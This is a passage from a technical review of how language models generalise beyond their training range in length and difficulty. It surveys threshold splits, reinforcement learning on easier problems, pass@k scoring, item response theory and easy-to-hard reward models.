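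On the output-length split, the universal transformer scored about 66%. Csordás and colleagues later raised this to 77%, and to 81% with relative position encodings, but improved only slightly on the earlier MCD results. Handling longer queries well evidently does not ensure that a model can handle new combinations.

Keysers and colleagues also found that compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length explained only 11% to 22%. This comparison favours compound divergence, because they designed most of the splits to vary it, and length changed only as a by-product. Length also seems to make the task harder in its own right, since accuracy on the output-length split was lower than that split's compound divergence would predict.

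### When length is the hardest test

On Spider, the order of difficulty is different. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) compared several ways of dividing Spider's questions, including a new one, the likelihood split, which tests on the questions to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the lowest probability. This is a threshold split in which c(x) is the negative logarithm of that probability. To keep GPT-2 from scoring questions it had trained on, they divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a copy fine-tuned on the other two.

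Longer questions usually have lower probabilities, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Godbole and Jia therefore made a second split that selects the least probable questions within each length. The table shows the accuracy of T5-base, a medium-sized T5 model, after training on each split.

| Spider split | What is different about the test questions | Accuracy |
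|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing systematic | 78.6% |
| Likelihood, within each length | Less probable wording | 71.3% |
| Compound divergence | New combinations in the database query | 66.2% |
| Likelihood | Less probable wording, often longer | 66.0% |
| Template | Query patterns absent from training | 60.1% |
| Length | Longer questions | 50.0% |

Here the length split is the hardest, whereas on CFQ new combinations were much harder than greater length. The order depends on the model as well as the data. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on Spider, the one-directional LSTM did best on the length split, scoring 12.7%, compared with 4.6% on the compound-divergence split and 1.0% on the template split, while T5 did worst on the length split.

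The direction of a split also affects how hard the test is. When Godbole and Jia trained T5-base on the less probable questions and tested it on the more probable ones, accuracy was 83.9%, higher than on the random split. The test questions differ from the training questions in both directions, so a difference between the two sets does not by itself make a test hard.

On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, selecting the least probable sentences within each length lowered one large model's accuracy slightly, from 82.6% to 81.6%. Longer sentences therefore do not explain why the likelihood split was difficult on SNLI, although they explain part of its difficulty on Spider.

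### New behaviour and new structure in programs

A training method can succeed beyond the training range along one dimension but lose accuracy along another. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026), transformers receive 1,000 input-output pairs and must write an arithmetic program that produces them. The programs have one input and at most six operators, such as addition or sine. There are about seven million such programs.

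Voigt and colleagues described each program by two sets of 32 numbers, one summarising the shape of its output curve and the other the structure of its code. They measured each program's distance from the centre of all programs, first by behaviour and then by structure. In each case, they set the threshold at the distance that contains 80% of the programs. They trained on programs inside the threshold and tested on unseen programs from both sides.

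| Dimension | First attempt right, inside → outside | At least one of ten right, inside → outside |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% → 13.1% | 35.9% → 36.6% |
| Structure | 18.8% → 13.0% | 41.6% → 30.5% |

First-attempt accuracy barely fell above the behaviour threshold, but fell by about 30% in relative terms above the structure threshold. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models can often build an unfamiliar function from familiar pieces of code, but have difficulty producing unfamiliar code structures.

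The models also varied in size, from two to eight layers. Each doubling of the computing power used added roughly the same number of points to accuracy. Larger models produced more correct programs both inside and outside the threshold. For behaviour, accuracy rose together on the two sides, but for structure it rose faster inside, so the larger models had a greater disadvantage on new structures.

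The models' first attempts failed 87% of the time on both sides of the threshold, so the unchanged score for behaviour does not mean that they had mastered new behaviour. Distance from the centre may also be a poor measure of difficulty. Training a control model on the full range would show whether the structurally unusual programs are harder even when a model has seen similar ones. The models wrote their programs without a chain of thought, so the result may not apply to models that reason first.

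### From success to a learned algorithm

Researchers often take success above the threshold as a sign that the model has learned an algorithm. *The Imitation Game* (2025) claims that successful length generalisation implies the model has extracted a general structural pattern from its training data. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) more cautiously calls length generalisation "a natural test" of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern.

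Bayes' rule shows how much a successful test should change one's mind. For the intended rule and a particular shortcut,

odds after the test = odds before × P(success | rule) / P(success | shortcut).

If the rule always passes the test and the shortcut passes 1% of the time, a success multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 100. If the shortcut also always passes, the odds stay the same. For example, a shortcut that sorts correctly except across large gaps passes random tests on long lists. More of these lists would not help distinguish it from the rule, but a few short lists with large gaps would.

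The strong claim is therefore partly right. The two-layer sorting models had learned a method that works at lengths far beyond training, so they had not just memorised lists. But the method was not a fully general way to sort. High accuracy on long examples is good evidence that a model's procedure does not depend on the training length, and weaker evidence that it is the intended procedure.

An experimenter can strengthen the case by looking for inputs on which a specific rival would fail. Random testing is unlikely to find them all. For example, only about one in 10³⁹ random lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 256 consists entirely of consecutive numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues built such lists deliberately. On these lists, one-layer methods trained at length 32 got 89% of predictions right, while two-layer methods got all of them right. Experimenters can also test dimensions other than length,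 since a model that matches familiar query patterns might pass a length test but fail on new combinations.

Evidence from inside the network can narrow the possibilities further. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to turn small transformers into readable programs. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. Their method translates a network into a program whose operations correspond to the network's attention and other calculations, then removes parts that barely affect the output. They counted the simplified program as faithful if it matched the network's complete output on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

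| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, gave a short program | Failed to generalise | Of these, gave a short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the initial translation of a four-layer model had more than 16 million lines, and the final program had three. The final program counts how often each symbol occurs and chooses the most common one. This is much more direct evidence of an algorithm than a test score. The five languages on which models generalised but the method produced no program are harder to interpret, because the method can fail even when a simple program exists.

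A recovered program can also reveal limits that don't show up in the test. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets so far. One unclosed bracket shifts the difference between them by about 1/150 in a string of 150 symbols, but by only 1/15,000 in a string of 15,000. If the string is long enough, a network with limited precision can't detect the difference, even though it uses a sensible algorithm and passes every test up to 150 symbols.

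A proof can cover every length, which no finite test can do. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines length generalisation as low error on problems of arbitrarily large complexity, once the training examples are complex enough. It proves that state-space models, a type of recurrent network, can achieve this if they can use external tools and are trained on carefully constructed data. The theorem's guarantee holds only for models that meet its assumptions, so an experimenter still has to check that a particular trained model meets them.

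A proof about one trained network would have to start from its actual weights. Huang and colleagues prove that their initial translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by simpler linear ones, but the translation is 16 million lines long and difficult to reason about. The three-line program is easy to prove correct at every length, but that proof would apply to the network only if the two were also proved to give the same answer on every input. A 90% match on random inputs falls far short of such a proof.

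## Threshold splits for pretrained models

Most of the experiments described so far used small networks trained from scratch, so the experimenters knew every example in the training data. A pretrained language model has already learned from an enormous collection of text. If an experimenter fine-tunes such a model on sums of up to 20 digits, the threshold applies only to the fine-tuning data, and the pretraining text may well contain longer sums.

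A large training set can contain many long examples even if they are rare. If one document in a million contains a sum of more than 20 digits, a collection of a billion documents includes a thousand such documents. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* plotted the lengths of proofs in a public archive and of solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found a long tail of rare, very long cases in both. A test above τ may therefore be only a reweighted shift, in which cases that are rare in training are more common in the test.

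Splitting the fine-tuning data at a threshold can still show how training on easy examples affects accuracy on harder ones, if the experimenter also tests the model before fine-tuning. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 60% on examples above τ. If it scored 58% before, the fine-tuning made little difference. If it scored 10%, the fine-tuning helped a lot, but the model may have learned a new method or merely started using one it had learned in pretraining. If it scored 90%, the fine-tuning made it less accurate on the harder examples.

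### Regaining control

Experimenters have four main ways to find out more about what came from pretraining:

- Write a new generator. With random names and numbers, the model is very unlikely to have seen the test problems themselves, though it may have seen other problems that were just as complex.
- Pretrain a model from scratch on generated data. This gives full control over both stages of training, but usually only for a small model and an artificial task.
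- Estimate the complexity of the pretraining text, either by searching the text if it is public or by measuring similar public data. This gives a likely range, not a firm limit.
- Give the original model many attempts at each test problem, which can reveal solutions that it produces only occasionally.

The usual score for the last method is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

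1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in p = 1% of samples, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in k = 128 samples. Training that raises p from 1% to 60% therefore raises pass@1 by 59 percentage points but pass@128 by only about 28, because the original model could already find the solution. Like the oracle accuracy of looped transformers, pass@k is not very informative when answers are easy to guess.

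### Parity and LaMDA in 2022

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* fine-tuned LaMDA, a family of Google language models, on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The four models had 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. The training strings were 10 to 21 bits long according to the main text (an appendix gives 3 to 20), and the test strings were 3 to 40 bits long. All four models did well within the training range and failed outside it in much the same way, although the largest was about 260 times the size of the smallest.

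In a second version, every string had 30 bits and only the number of 1s varied, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than chance outside it. Longer inputs and untrained positions cannot explain this failure, because the length never changed. Outside the range, the models tended to give one answer for strings with many more 0s than 1s and the other answer for strings with many more 1s than 0s. This suggests they had learned to estimate the number of 1s and look up the answer, which works only for numbers that occurred in training.

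Fine-tuning the models to use a "scratchpad", in which they wrote the running parity after each bit, did not solve the problem. On strings that were too long, even the early steps of the scratchpad contained errors. Padding the strings so that every bit was the same distance from its scratchpad step helped, but large errors remained.

Examples in the prompt worked much better. The researchers rephrased parity as a story about people who flip or don't flip a coin, and gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model a few worked solutions of three or four steps. Without fine-tuning, the model extended the pattern to 20 steps with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt improved results further on the coin task, but not on a task of following short programs, which the model did badly before fine-tuning. The advantage seems to have depended on skills learned in pretraining.

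In 2022, experimenters had to put the scratchpad format into the prompt. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being shown how. The LaMDA fine-tuning results are therefore weak evidence about these models. More recent experiments test whether reinforcement learning on easier problems also improves a model's performance on harder ones.

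### Reinforcement learning on easier problems

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built matched sets of training and test problems, split at a complexity threshold. They wrote 40 problem generators in six areas of mathematics and gave each its own measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix or the number of corners of a polygon. They set the threshold at level 2, where the original model solved fewer than half of the training problems, so that the model had room to improve.

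They then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Improvement above the threshold varied greatly between tasks. On logic puzzles, where the original model scored 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points on new problems within the training range and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, where it scored under 15%, accuracy rose by 31 points within the training range and by 8 points above it. The gain on harder problems was about 87% of the gain within the training range for logic puzzles, but only about 26% for geometry.

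Raising the threshold did not always help. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. If each score came from 100 problems, as in the study's tests of other models, this difference could easily be due to chance. At level 5, accuracy was 3% before training and stayed at 3%, even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

Comparing a model before and after training can show that training changed its performance, but not that the content of the easy problems caused the change. Models may also improve because they learn the required answer format. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study in which GRPO substantially improved mathematics scores even with spurious rewards. Training a second copy of the model on the same problems with random rewards would show how much of the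 gain above τ does not come from solving easier problems correctly.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on the same threshold split. In their planning task, the model must work out the shortest time needed to finish a job when some steps can happen at the same time. To mow a lawn, for example, a person first gets the mower out (5 minutes). Checking the petrol (5 minutes) and the parts (15 minutes) can then happen together, before starting the mower (5 minutes) and mowing (60 minutes). The shortest time is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

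They drew each plan as a graph and defined its complexity as the number of nodes plus the number of edges. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 802 plans of complexity 14 or lower and tested them on plans both below and above that value. The four methods were:

- supervised fine-tuning on the final answers alone
- supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model
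- repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions
- GRPO, with a reward for a correct answer in the right format

GRPO did best on the harder plans. The two methods that used written-out solutions also improved accuracy there, while training on answers alone did not. This last finding agrees with the LaMDA results for models that learn to give answers directly. The comparison favours GRPO somewhat, because it used much more computing power than the other methods.

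Accuracy on harder plans also depended on how the plans were written. When Lin and colleagues trained models on plans written as graphs and tested them on the same kind of plans in ordinary English, performance often hardly improved or got worse. One model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps when it was given a plan in English. That shortcut gives the right answer when every step has to wait for the one before, but fails when steps can overlap. These models often handled harder plans better in a familiar format than in an unfamiliar one.

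Training on easy problems can also make a model less likely to find solutions to other problems. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on MATH problems improved the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly on the easy ones. Training on easy problems lowered pass@k, while training on hard problems raised it but improved ordinary accuracy only a little.

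*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. A model that trains on easy problems may become almost certain to solve familiar problems and almost certain to fail on others. Suppose it solves each of two problems in half of its attempts before training, and afterwards always solves one and never solves the other. Average pass@1 stays at 50%, but average pass@8 falls from 99.6% to 50%. Reporting both scores on problems above the threshold would reveal this loss.

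### Can reinforcement learning go beyond pretraining?

Ni and colleagues argue that GRPO can only strengthen what pretraining has already made possible. Let Q be the probability that the original model solves a problem. Under an idealised form of the training objective, the probability after training is

Qa / (1 − Q + Qa), with a = e^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a = 100, a problem that the original model solves 1% of the time rises to 50%, while one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts rises only to about 1%. If Q is zero, it stays at zero.

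The formula describes the best possible policy for each training problem separately and does not cover problems above τ that training never includes. A neural network uses the same weights for all problems, so training on easier ones can raise the probability of solving harder ones, as it did with the logic puzzles in *OMEGA*.

Three studies pretrained small models on artificial data so that they could control what each stage of training contained.

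| Study | Pretraining range | Reinforcement learning range | Harder test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | 1 or 2 steps | 1, 2 or 3 steps | 3 steps | 0% before and after |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 to 10 operations | 11 to 14 operations | 15 to 20 operations | Pass@128 improved |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Single rewriting steps, in chains | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 | None solved in 1,024 attempts before; often solved within 16 after |

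Ni and colleagues trained a model with about 45 million parameters to apply a fixed substitution to every character in a string, up to three times. When its pretraining data contained no three-step problems, the model could not learn to solve them through reinforcement learning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy on three-step problems by 8 points when they made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, and by 39 points when they made up a third.

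Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied a 100-million-parameter model using word problems that each required a known number of arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses were unlikely to count. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems within the range of operation counts used in pretraining. It improved pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42% when the training problems were slightly beyond that range, but training on problems far beyond it helped much less.

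Another experiment set the same arithmetic in two kinds of story. Pretraining covered the first kind fully but included only the simplest problems of the second kind. When the second kind made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve even the hardest problems of that kind. When it made up 0.1% or none, reinforcement learning failed. An experimenter who knew only the fine-tuning data could not have predicted this difference.

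*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add something new. The model shortened strings by applying rules one at a time, and had to finish within 256 tokens. At level 1, the shortest step-by-step solution fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, and each further level adds another step. Before reinforcement learning, the model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5.

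The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could develop its own shortcuts. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". During training, the model began to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. It reused such shortcuts on later problems, including some at levels not covered in training. The researchers could check every step against the known rules, and most of the shortcuts were valid.

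However, levels 4 and 5 are hard mainly because of the 256-token limit. With a larger limit, the original model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find more compact methods, which is different from carrying out a longer procedure correctly. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplified logical circuits.

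The three results are compatible. GRPO trains a model by comparing its better and worse attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The model that had never seen three steps had no successes to learn from. The other two studies included training problems that the model could sometimes solve, and what it learned from them also helped on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but solves in at least one of several attempts.

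### A threshold in the prompt

Experimenters can also apply the threshold to the examples in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami et al., 2024) gives the model worked examples of simple word problems, followed by a harder problem to solve. The problems describe, for instance, how many apples various people have. A generator builds each problem from a proof, so the proof's depth and the number of facts it uses are known.

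For each level of complexity, the researchers generated 400 test problems and compared four prompts:

- no examples
- examples with only one proof step
- examples with a range of complexities, all simpler than the test problem
- examples as complex as the test problem

In one experiment, the examples had depths of 1 to 5 and the test problems had depths of 6 to 10. Each proof step combined at most one earlier conclusion with facts stated in the problem. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B, both from 2024, were almost perfect on the test problems. In a harder experiment, proof steps could combine two earlier conclusions. The examples had depths of 1 and 2, and the test problems had depths of 3 to 6. Both models' accuracy fell towards zero at the greatest depths.

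The prompt with equally complex examples plays the same role as a full-range control. If the models had failed because the other examples were too simple, this prompt should have helped consistently. It often helped at lower depths, but in many cases the prompt with no examples worked just as well. Llama3-8B even did worse with the equally complex examples on some tasks, often because it commented on the series of examples instead of answering the question. The range of the examples was therefore not the main limit on these models' performance.

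In the harder experiment, the number of sentences grows exponentially with depth. Deeper problems therefore also contain many more facts, so the fall in accuracy cannot be attributed to depth alone. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did better than the other models, but Opedal and colleagues still generated a test set on which it scored only 5%.

### Testing without a known threshold

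Even when a model's training range is unknown, an experimenter can increase problem complexity until the model fails. Rameshkumar and colleagues did this with the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), which contains 2,220 problems. They varied lookahead, the number of search steps needed to identify the right next node, from 2 to 800, and gave the start node 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. They tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini without training them further, and tried the larger o3 on a small part of the dataset. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025.

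The reasoning models had looked nearly perfect on the earlier benchmark, whose "hard" graphs had an average lookahead of at most about 1.8. On DeepRD, their accuracy in finding a complete path dropped at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

In a second task, Rameshkumar and colleagues rewrote the graphs as statements such as "everyone who is A is B" and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy fell earlier, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32 for the reasoning models. It settled near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, as expected from guessing.

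The models' failures on long chains, which require no search, depended on the order in which the prompt listed the links. When the links were listed in path order, all the models were almost perfect. Shuffling the links did not change the length of the prompt or the answer, so length alone cannot explain the failures. The models had trouble finding the next link in a shuffled list.

R1's written reasoning shows the same problem. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that no path existed, it had missed a link partway along the path. In the other five, it had missed one of the start node's branches. After such a mistake, it usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. A model that missed just 1% of the links it needed would fail to follow a 300-step path to its end 95% of the time. The collapse at high lookaheads may therefore reflect small, repeated errors rather than a change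 of method at some threshold.

### How complex are real problems?

Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured the complexity of existing graphs and proofs. In a large graph of facts from Wikidata, about 99% of the pairs of nodes they examined needed a lookahead of less than 100. The result was similar for 24 other datasets combined, including citation networks and biological data. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, half the proofs had more than 16 lines and a quarter had more than 32.

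On this comparison, the models could handle most path questions in the graphs, but many of the proofs were longer than the lookahead at which the models began to fail. The comparison with proofs is weaker because the number of lines in a proof only roughly corresponds to lookahead. A line may be a routine calculation, and the steps of a proof are already given in order. In a more direct test, models had to find an error that the researchers had inserted into a proof. Accuracy dropped sharply for longer proofs, but the models also did worse on some unaltered proofs, partly because the dataset contains mistakes and unclear passages.

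Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that the models cannot generalise beyond the complexity typical of their training data. The measurements are consistent with this but do not establish it. Public graphs and proofs are a stand-in for pretraining text, and a graph in which most pairs of nodes are easy to connect can still contain some very hard pairs. People also do not ask about random pairs of nodes. A direct test would need models whose training range is known.

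### More recent models

The results for models from 2024 and early 2025 do not show where newer models fail. *LogicGraph* (2026) tested models on logic problems of three sizes, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, did best. The strongest models had success rates close to the maximum but found only a small share of the different valid proofs. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro rearranged stacks of blocks using plans close to the shortest possible. It did so even when the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, so familiar descriptions of blocks cannot explain its success.

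Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 1% of the hard routes in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, which tests navigation through real pages. It revisited a page in 92% of its attempts on those routes. It usually detected that it was looping but did not produce a better plan.

None of these three tests sets a threshold on the models' training data. They show that models can easily solve problems in a complexity range that the previous generation could not solve, so a generator that can produce harder problems is more useful than a fixed test set.

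### Output limits and code

A model can also fail because it reaches its output limit. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Rameshkumar and colleagues recount a dispute over a 2025 study that used puzzles of this kind, in which a critic objected that the models might have failed because of limits on their output rather than an inability to solve the puzzles.

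To rule this out in DeepRD, the researchers checked why each answer had ended. The reasoning models rarely reached the output limit and tended to write less as lookahead increased, so the limit does not explain their failures. V3 and GPT-4o did reach it on some problems, which makes their results harder to interpret.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) treats difficulty as a property of the problem, the model and the output limit together. The same problems can appear much harder for the same model when it has fewer tokens. An experimenter can report truncated answers separately and retest some of them with a larger limit. If 30% of answers are right, 50% are wrong and 20% are truncated, accuracy without the limit could be from 30% to 50%, assuming the finished answers would stay the same.

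Code can have the opposite effect, letting a model pass without doing the reasoning the experimenter meant to test. A short program for breadth-first search finds a path at a lookahead of 800 as reliably as at 2. If a model writes and runs such a program, its success shows that it recognised the problem and knew a suitable algorithm. That may be all a user needs, but it isn't evidence that the model can do a long search in its own chain of thought. Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote their proof problems in ordinary language partly to make them harder to solve with a program.

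A model may also follow an algorithm in its written reasoning without running any code. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15% of them with reasoning turned off and 92% with a low level of reasoning. High accuracy on mazes does not imply visual planning, because a model can turn the picture into a written grid and search that instead. Testing a model with and without reasoning, and with and without tools for running code, would show which of the two lets it handle larger problems.

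## Splitting existing datasets by difficulty

The generators described so far assign a complexity value to every example. Human-written questions rarely come with one, so splitting a school science test or a set of competition problems by difficulty requires a substitute. The usual substitutes are school grade, an expert's rating, the number of steps in a written solution, the length of the question or answer, and the share of models that answer correctly.

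These substitutes change what a split tests. A graph with twice the lookahead needs more of the same search, but a college chemistry question may need facts that no school question mentions. A model's failure on that question is weak evidence about whether a rule learned on easier questions carries over. Reference answers are also less reliable for hard questions, because the people who write them make more mistakes.

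The substitutes also differ in which questions they class as hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures on four sets of questions. A language model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly all of the measures, which suggests that those measures capture some kind of difficulty. But the correlations between the measures were fairly low, and a question on the hard side of a split by one measure could easily be on the easy side by another.

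Some developers ask a language model to rate the difficulty of each problem. In *DeReason* (2026), a small model scores each training problem from 1 to 5. Problems scored 4 or 5 go to reinforcement learning and the rest to supervised fine-tuning. This takes little compute, but it relies on a single model's estimate of difficulty.

### Letting models rank the questions

Item response theory offers a more systematic way to use models. Test designers developed it to place exam questions and students on a common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, every student has an ability θ, every question has a difficulty β, and

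P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)).

Only the difference between θ and β matters. When they are equal, the student has a 50% chance.

| | Question with β = −1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with θ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Student with θ = 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

Nobody knows θ or β in advance, so a computer estimates them together by searching for the values that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers.

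Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied this method with language models as the students. They used results from a public leaderboard, covering 4,354 to 5,870 models for each of six datasets. The datasets cover school science (ARC), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) and long stories such as murder mysteries (MuSR).

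The Rasch model doesn't account for guessing. A very weak language model should still get about 25% of four-option questions right, but the formula predicts almost 0%. Kordi and colleagues tried more flexible versions and got odd results, including one that placed questions no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale. They kept the simple version and checked it in two ways. Refitting it with a random quarter of the models hardly changed the order of the questions, and newer models that weren't in the leaderboard data also did worse on the questions it rated harder.

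They then sorted each dataset by β and cut it into ten equal bins, so only the order of the questions mattered. If every model answers every question, sorting by β gives the same order as sorting by the share of models that got each question right. Counting the correct answers to each question would therefore have given much the same bins.

These bins were a poor match for what people find hard. The highest correlations with human measures were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of solution steps in GSM8K. Neither correlation held across datasets. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH, and answer length had one of −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. A third-grade question that asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest bin, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade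 question about dams was in the easiest bin.

The choice of questions may partly explain the weak correlation. MATH problems have official levels from 1 to 5, and the leaderboard includes only level 5. A measure that separates easy problems from hard ones across all five levels can look useless within level 5 alone.

### Training on one tenth at a time

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin and tested them on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and compared each score with the same model's score before fine-tuning, which they call the zero-shot baseline.

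The gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, eventually turning into losses. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either, and on BBH it made models worse at them. On ARC, however, performance barely changed, whichever bin the models were trained on. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised moderately well across bins, while the Llama models mostly did not.

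A bin holds only about 1,200 questions in MMLU-Pro and about 76 in MuSR, and each combination uses one bin for training and one for testing. With so little data, the trend across many combinations is more reliable than any single score.

A model can also fall below the baseline for reasons other than difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues first fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones that the models had generated themselves. Training on the other datasets may have caused a similar but smaller drop, which would appear on the chart as a failure to generalise.

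### The case for easy training data

Hase and colleagues had reached a much more optimistic conclusion the year before. They defined a score called Supervision Gap Recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to what the model trained on, and "Unsupervised" is its accuracy with no training examples. The score is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they don't help at all.

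Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. They gave it eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In other experiments, they trained a probe or fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 160 examples. With examples in the prompt, the score was between 72% and 100% on all six human measures. For college science questions, high-school examples recovered 97% of the gap.

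Some of these figures are very uncertain:

| Test questions | Measure | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| MMLU (science) | High school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
| GSM8K | Solution steps | 79% | ±60 points |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |

Dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. Across all MMLU questions, examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only nine points, from 48% to 57%, so an error of two or three points in any of the three terms changes the score a lot. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the data do not rule out a score of zero. The result for school grades in ARC is much more certain.

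The GSM8K gap has a different weakness. The model solved 5% of all the problems without examples and 56% with eight. Eight examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so it could probably do most of these problems already and needed to be shown what was wanted. Hase and colleagues similarly think that easy examples bring out knowledge from pretraining, regardless of how hard the question is. They also argue that the examples do more than show the answer format, because trivially simple examples in the right format did not work as well as real ones. They tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA, not on GSM8K.

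### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) divided MATH by its official difficulty levels, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a judge trained on easy problems may still be useful on hard ones. The judge is a reward model, a network that scores solutions. Some of their reward models scored each step, some scored the whole solution, and some did both.

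One way to use such a model is weighted voting. The generator writes many solutions, the scores of solutions with the same final answer are added together, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. If three solutions reach 12 and score 0.2 each, while one reaches 15 and scores 0.9, weighted voting chooses 15 because 0.9 is higher than 0.6, although majority voting would choose 12. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones.

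They found a similar effect in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 300 interview-level problems, and a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose one of the 16. The chosen program passed every test on 32 problems. When the 34-billion-parameter model instead wrote a single program for each problem, always taking the most probable next token, that program passed every test on 18.

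The evidence is weaker when the reward model trains the generator. After supervised fine-tuning on easy problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of the 500 test problems. Reinforcement learning on questions from all levels, with a reward model trained on easy ones, raised this to 34.0%, above the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on every level. But the published percentages imply that the number of easy problems solved rose from 105 to 128 out of 238, while the number of hard ones rose only from 39 to 42 out of 262. Another method reached the same scores using only easy questions, and adding hard questions reduced the number of hard problems it solved to 28.

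So the reward models were good at choosing among solutions to hard problems, but these runs give little evidence that they could teach a generator to solve more of those problems.

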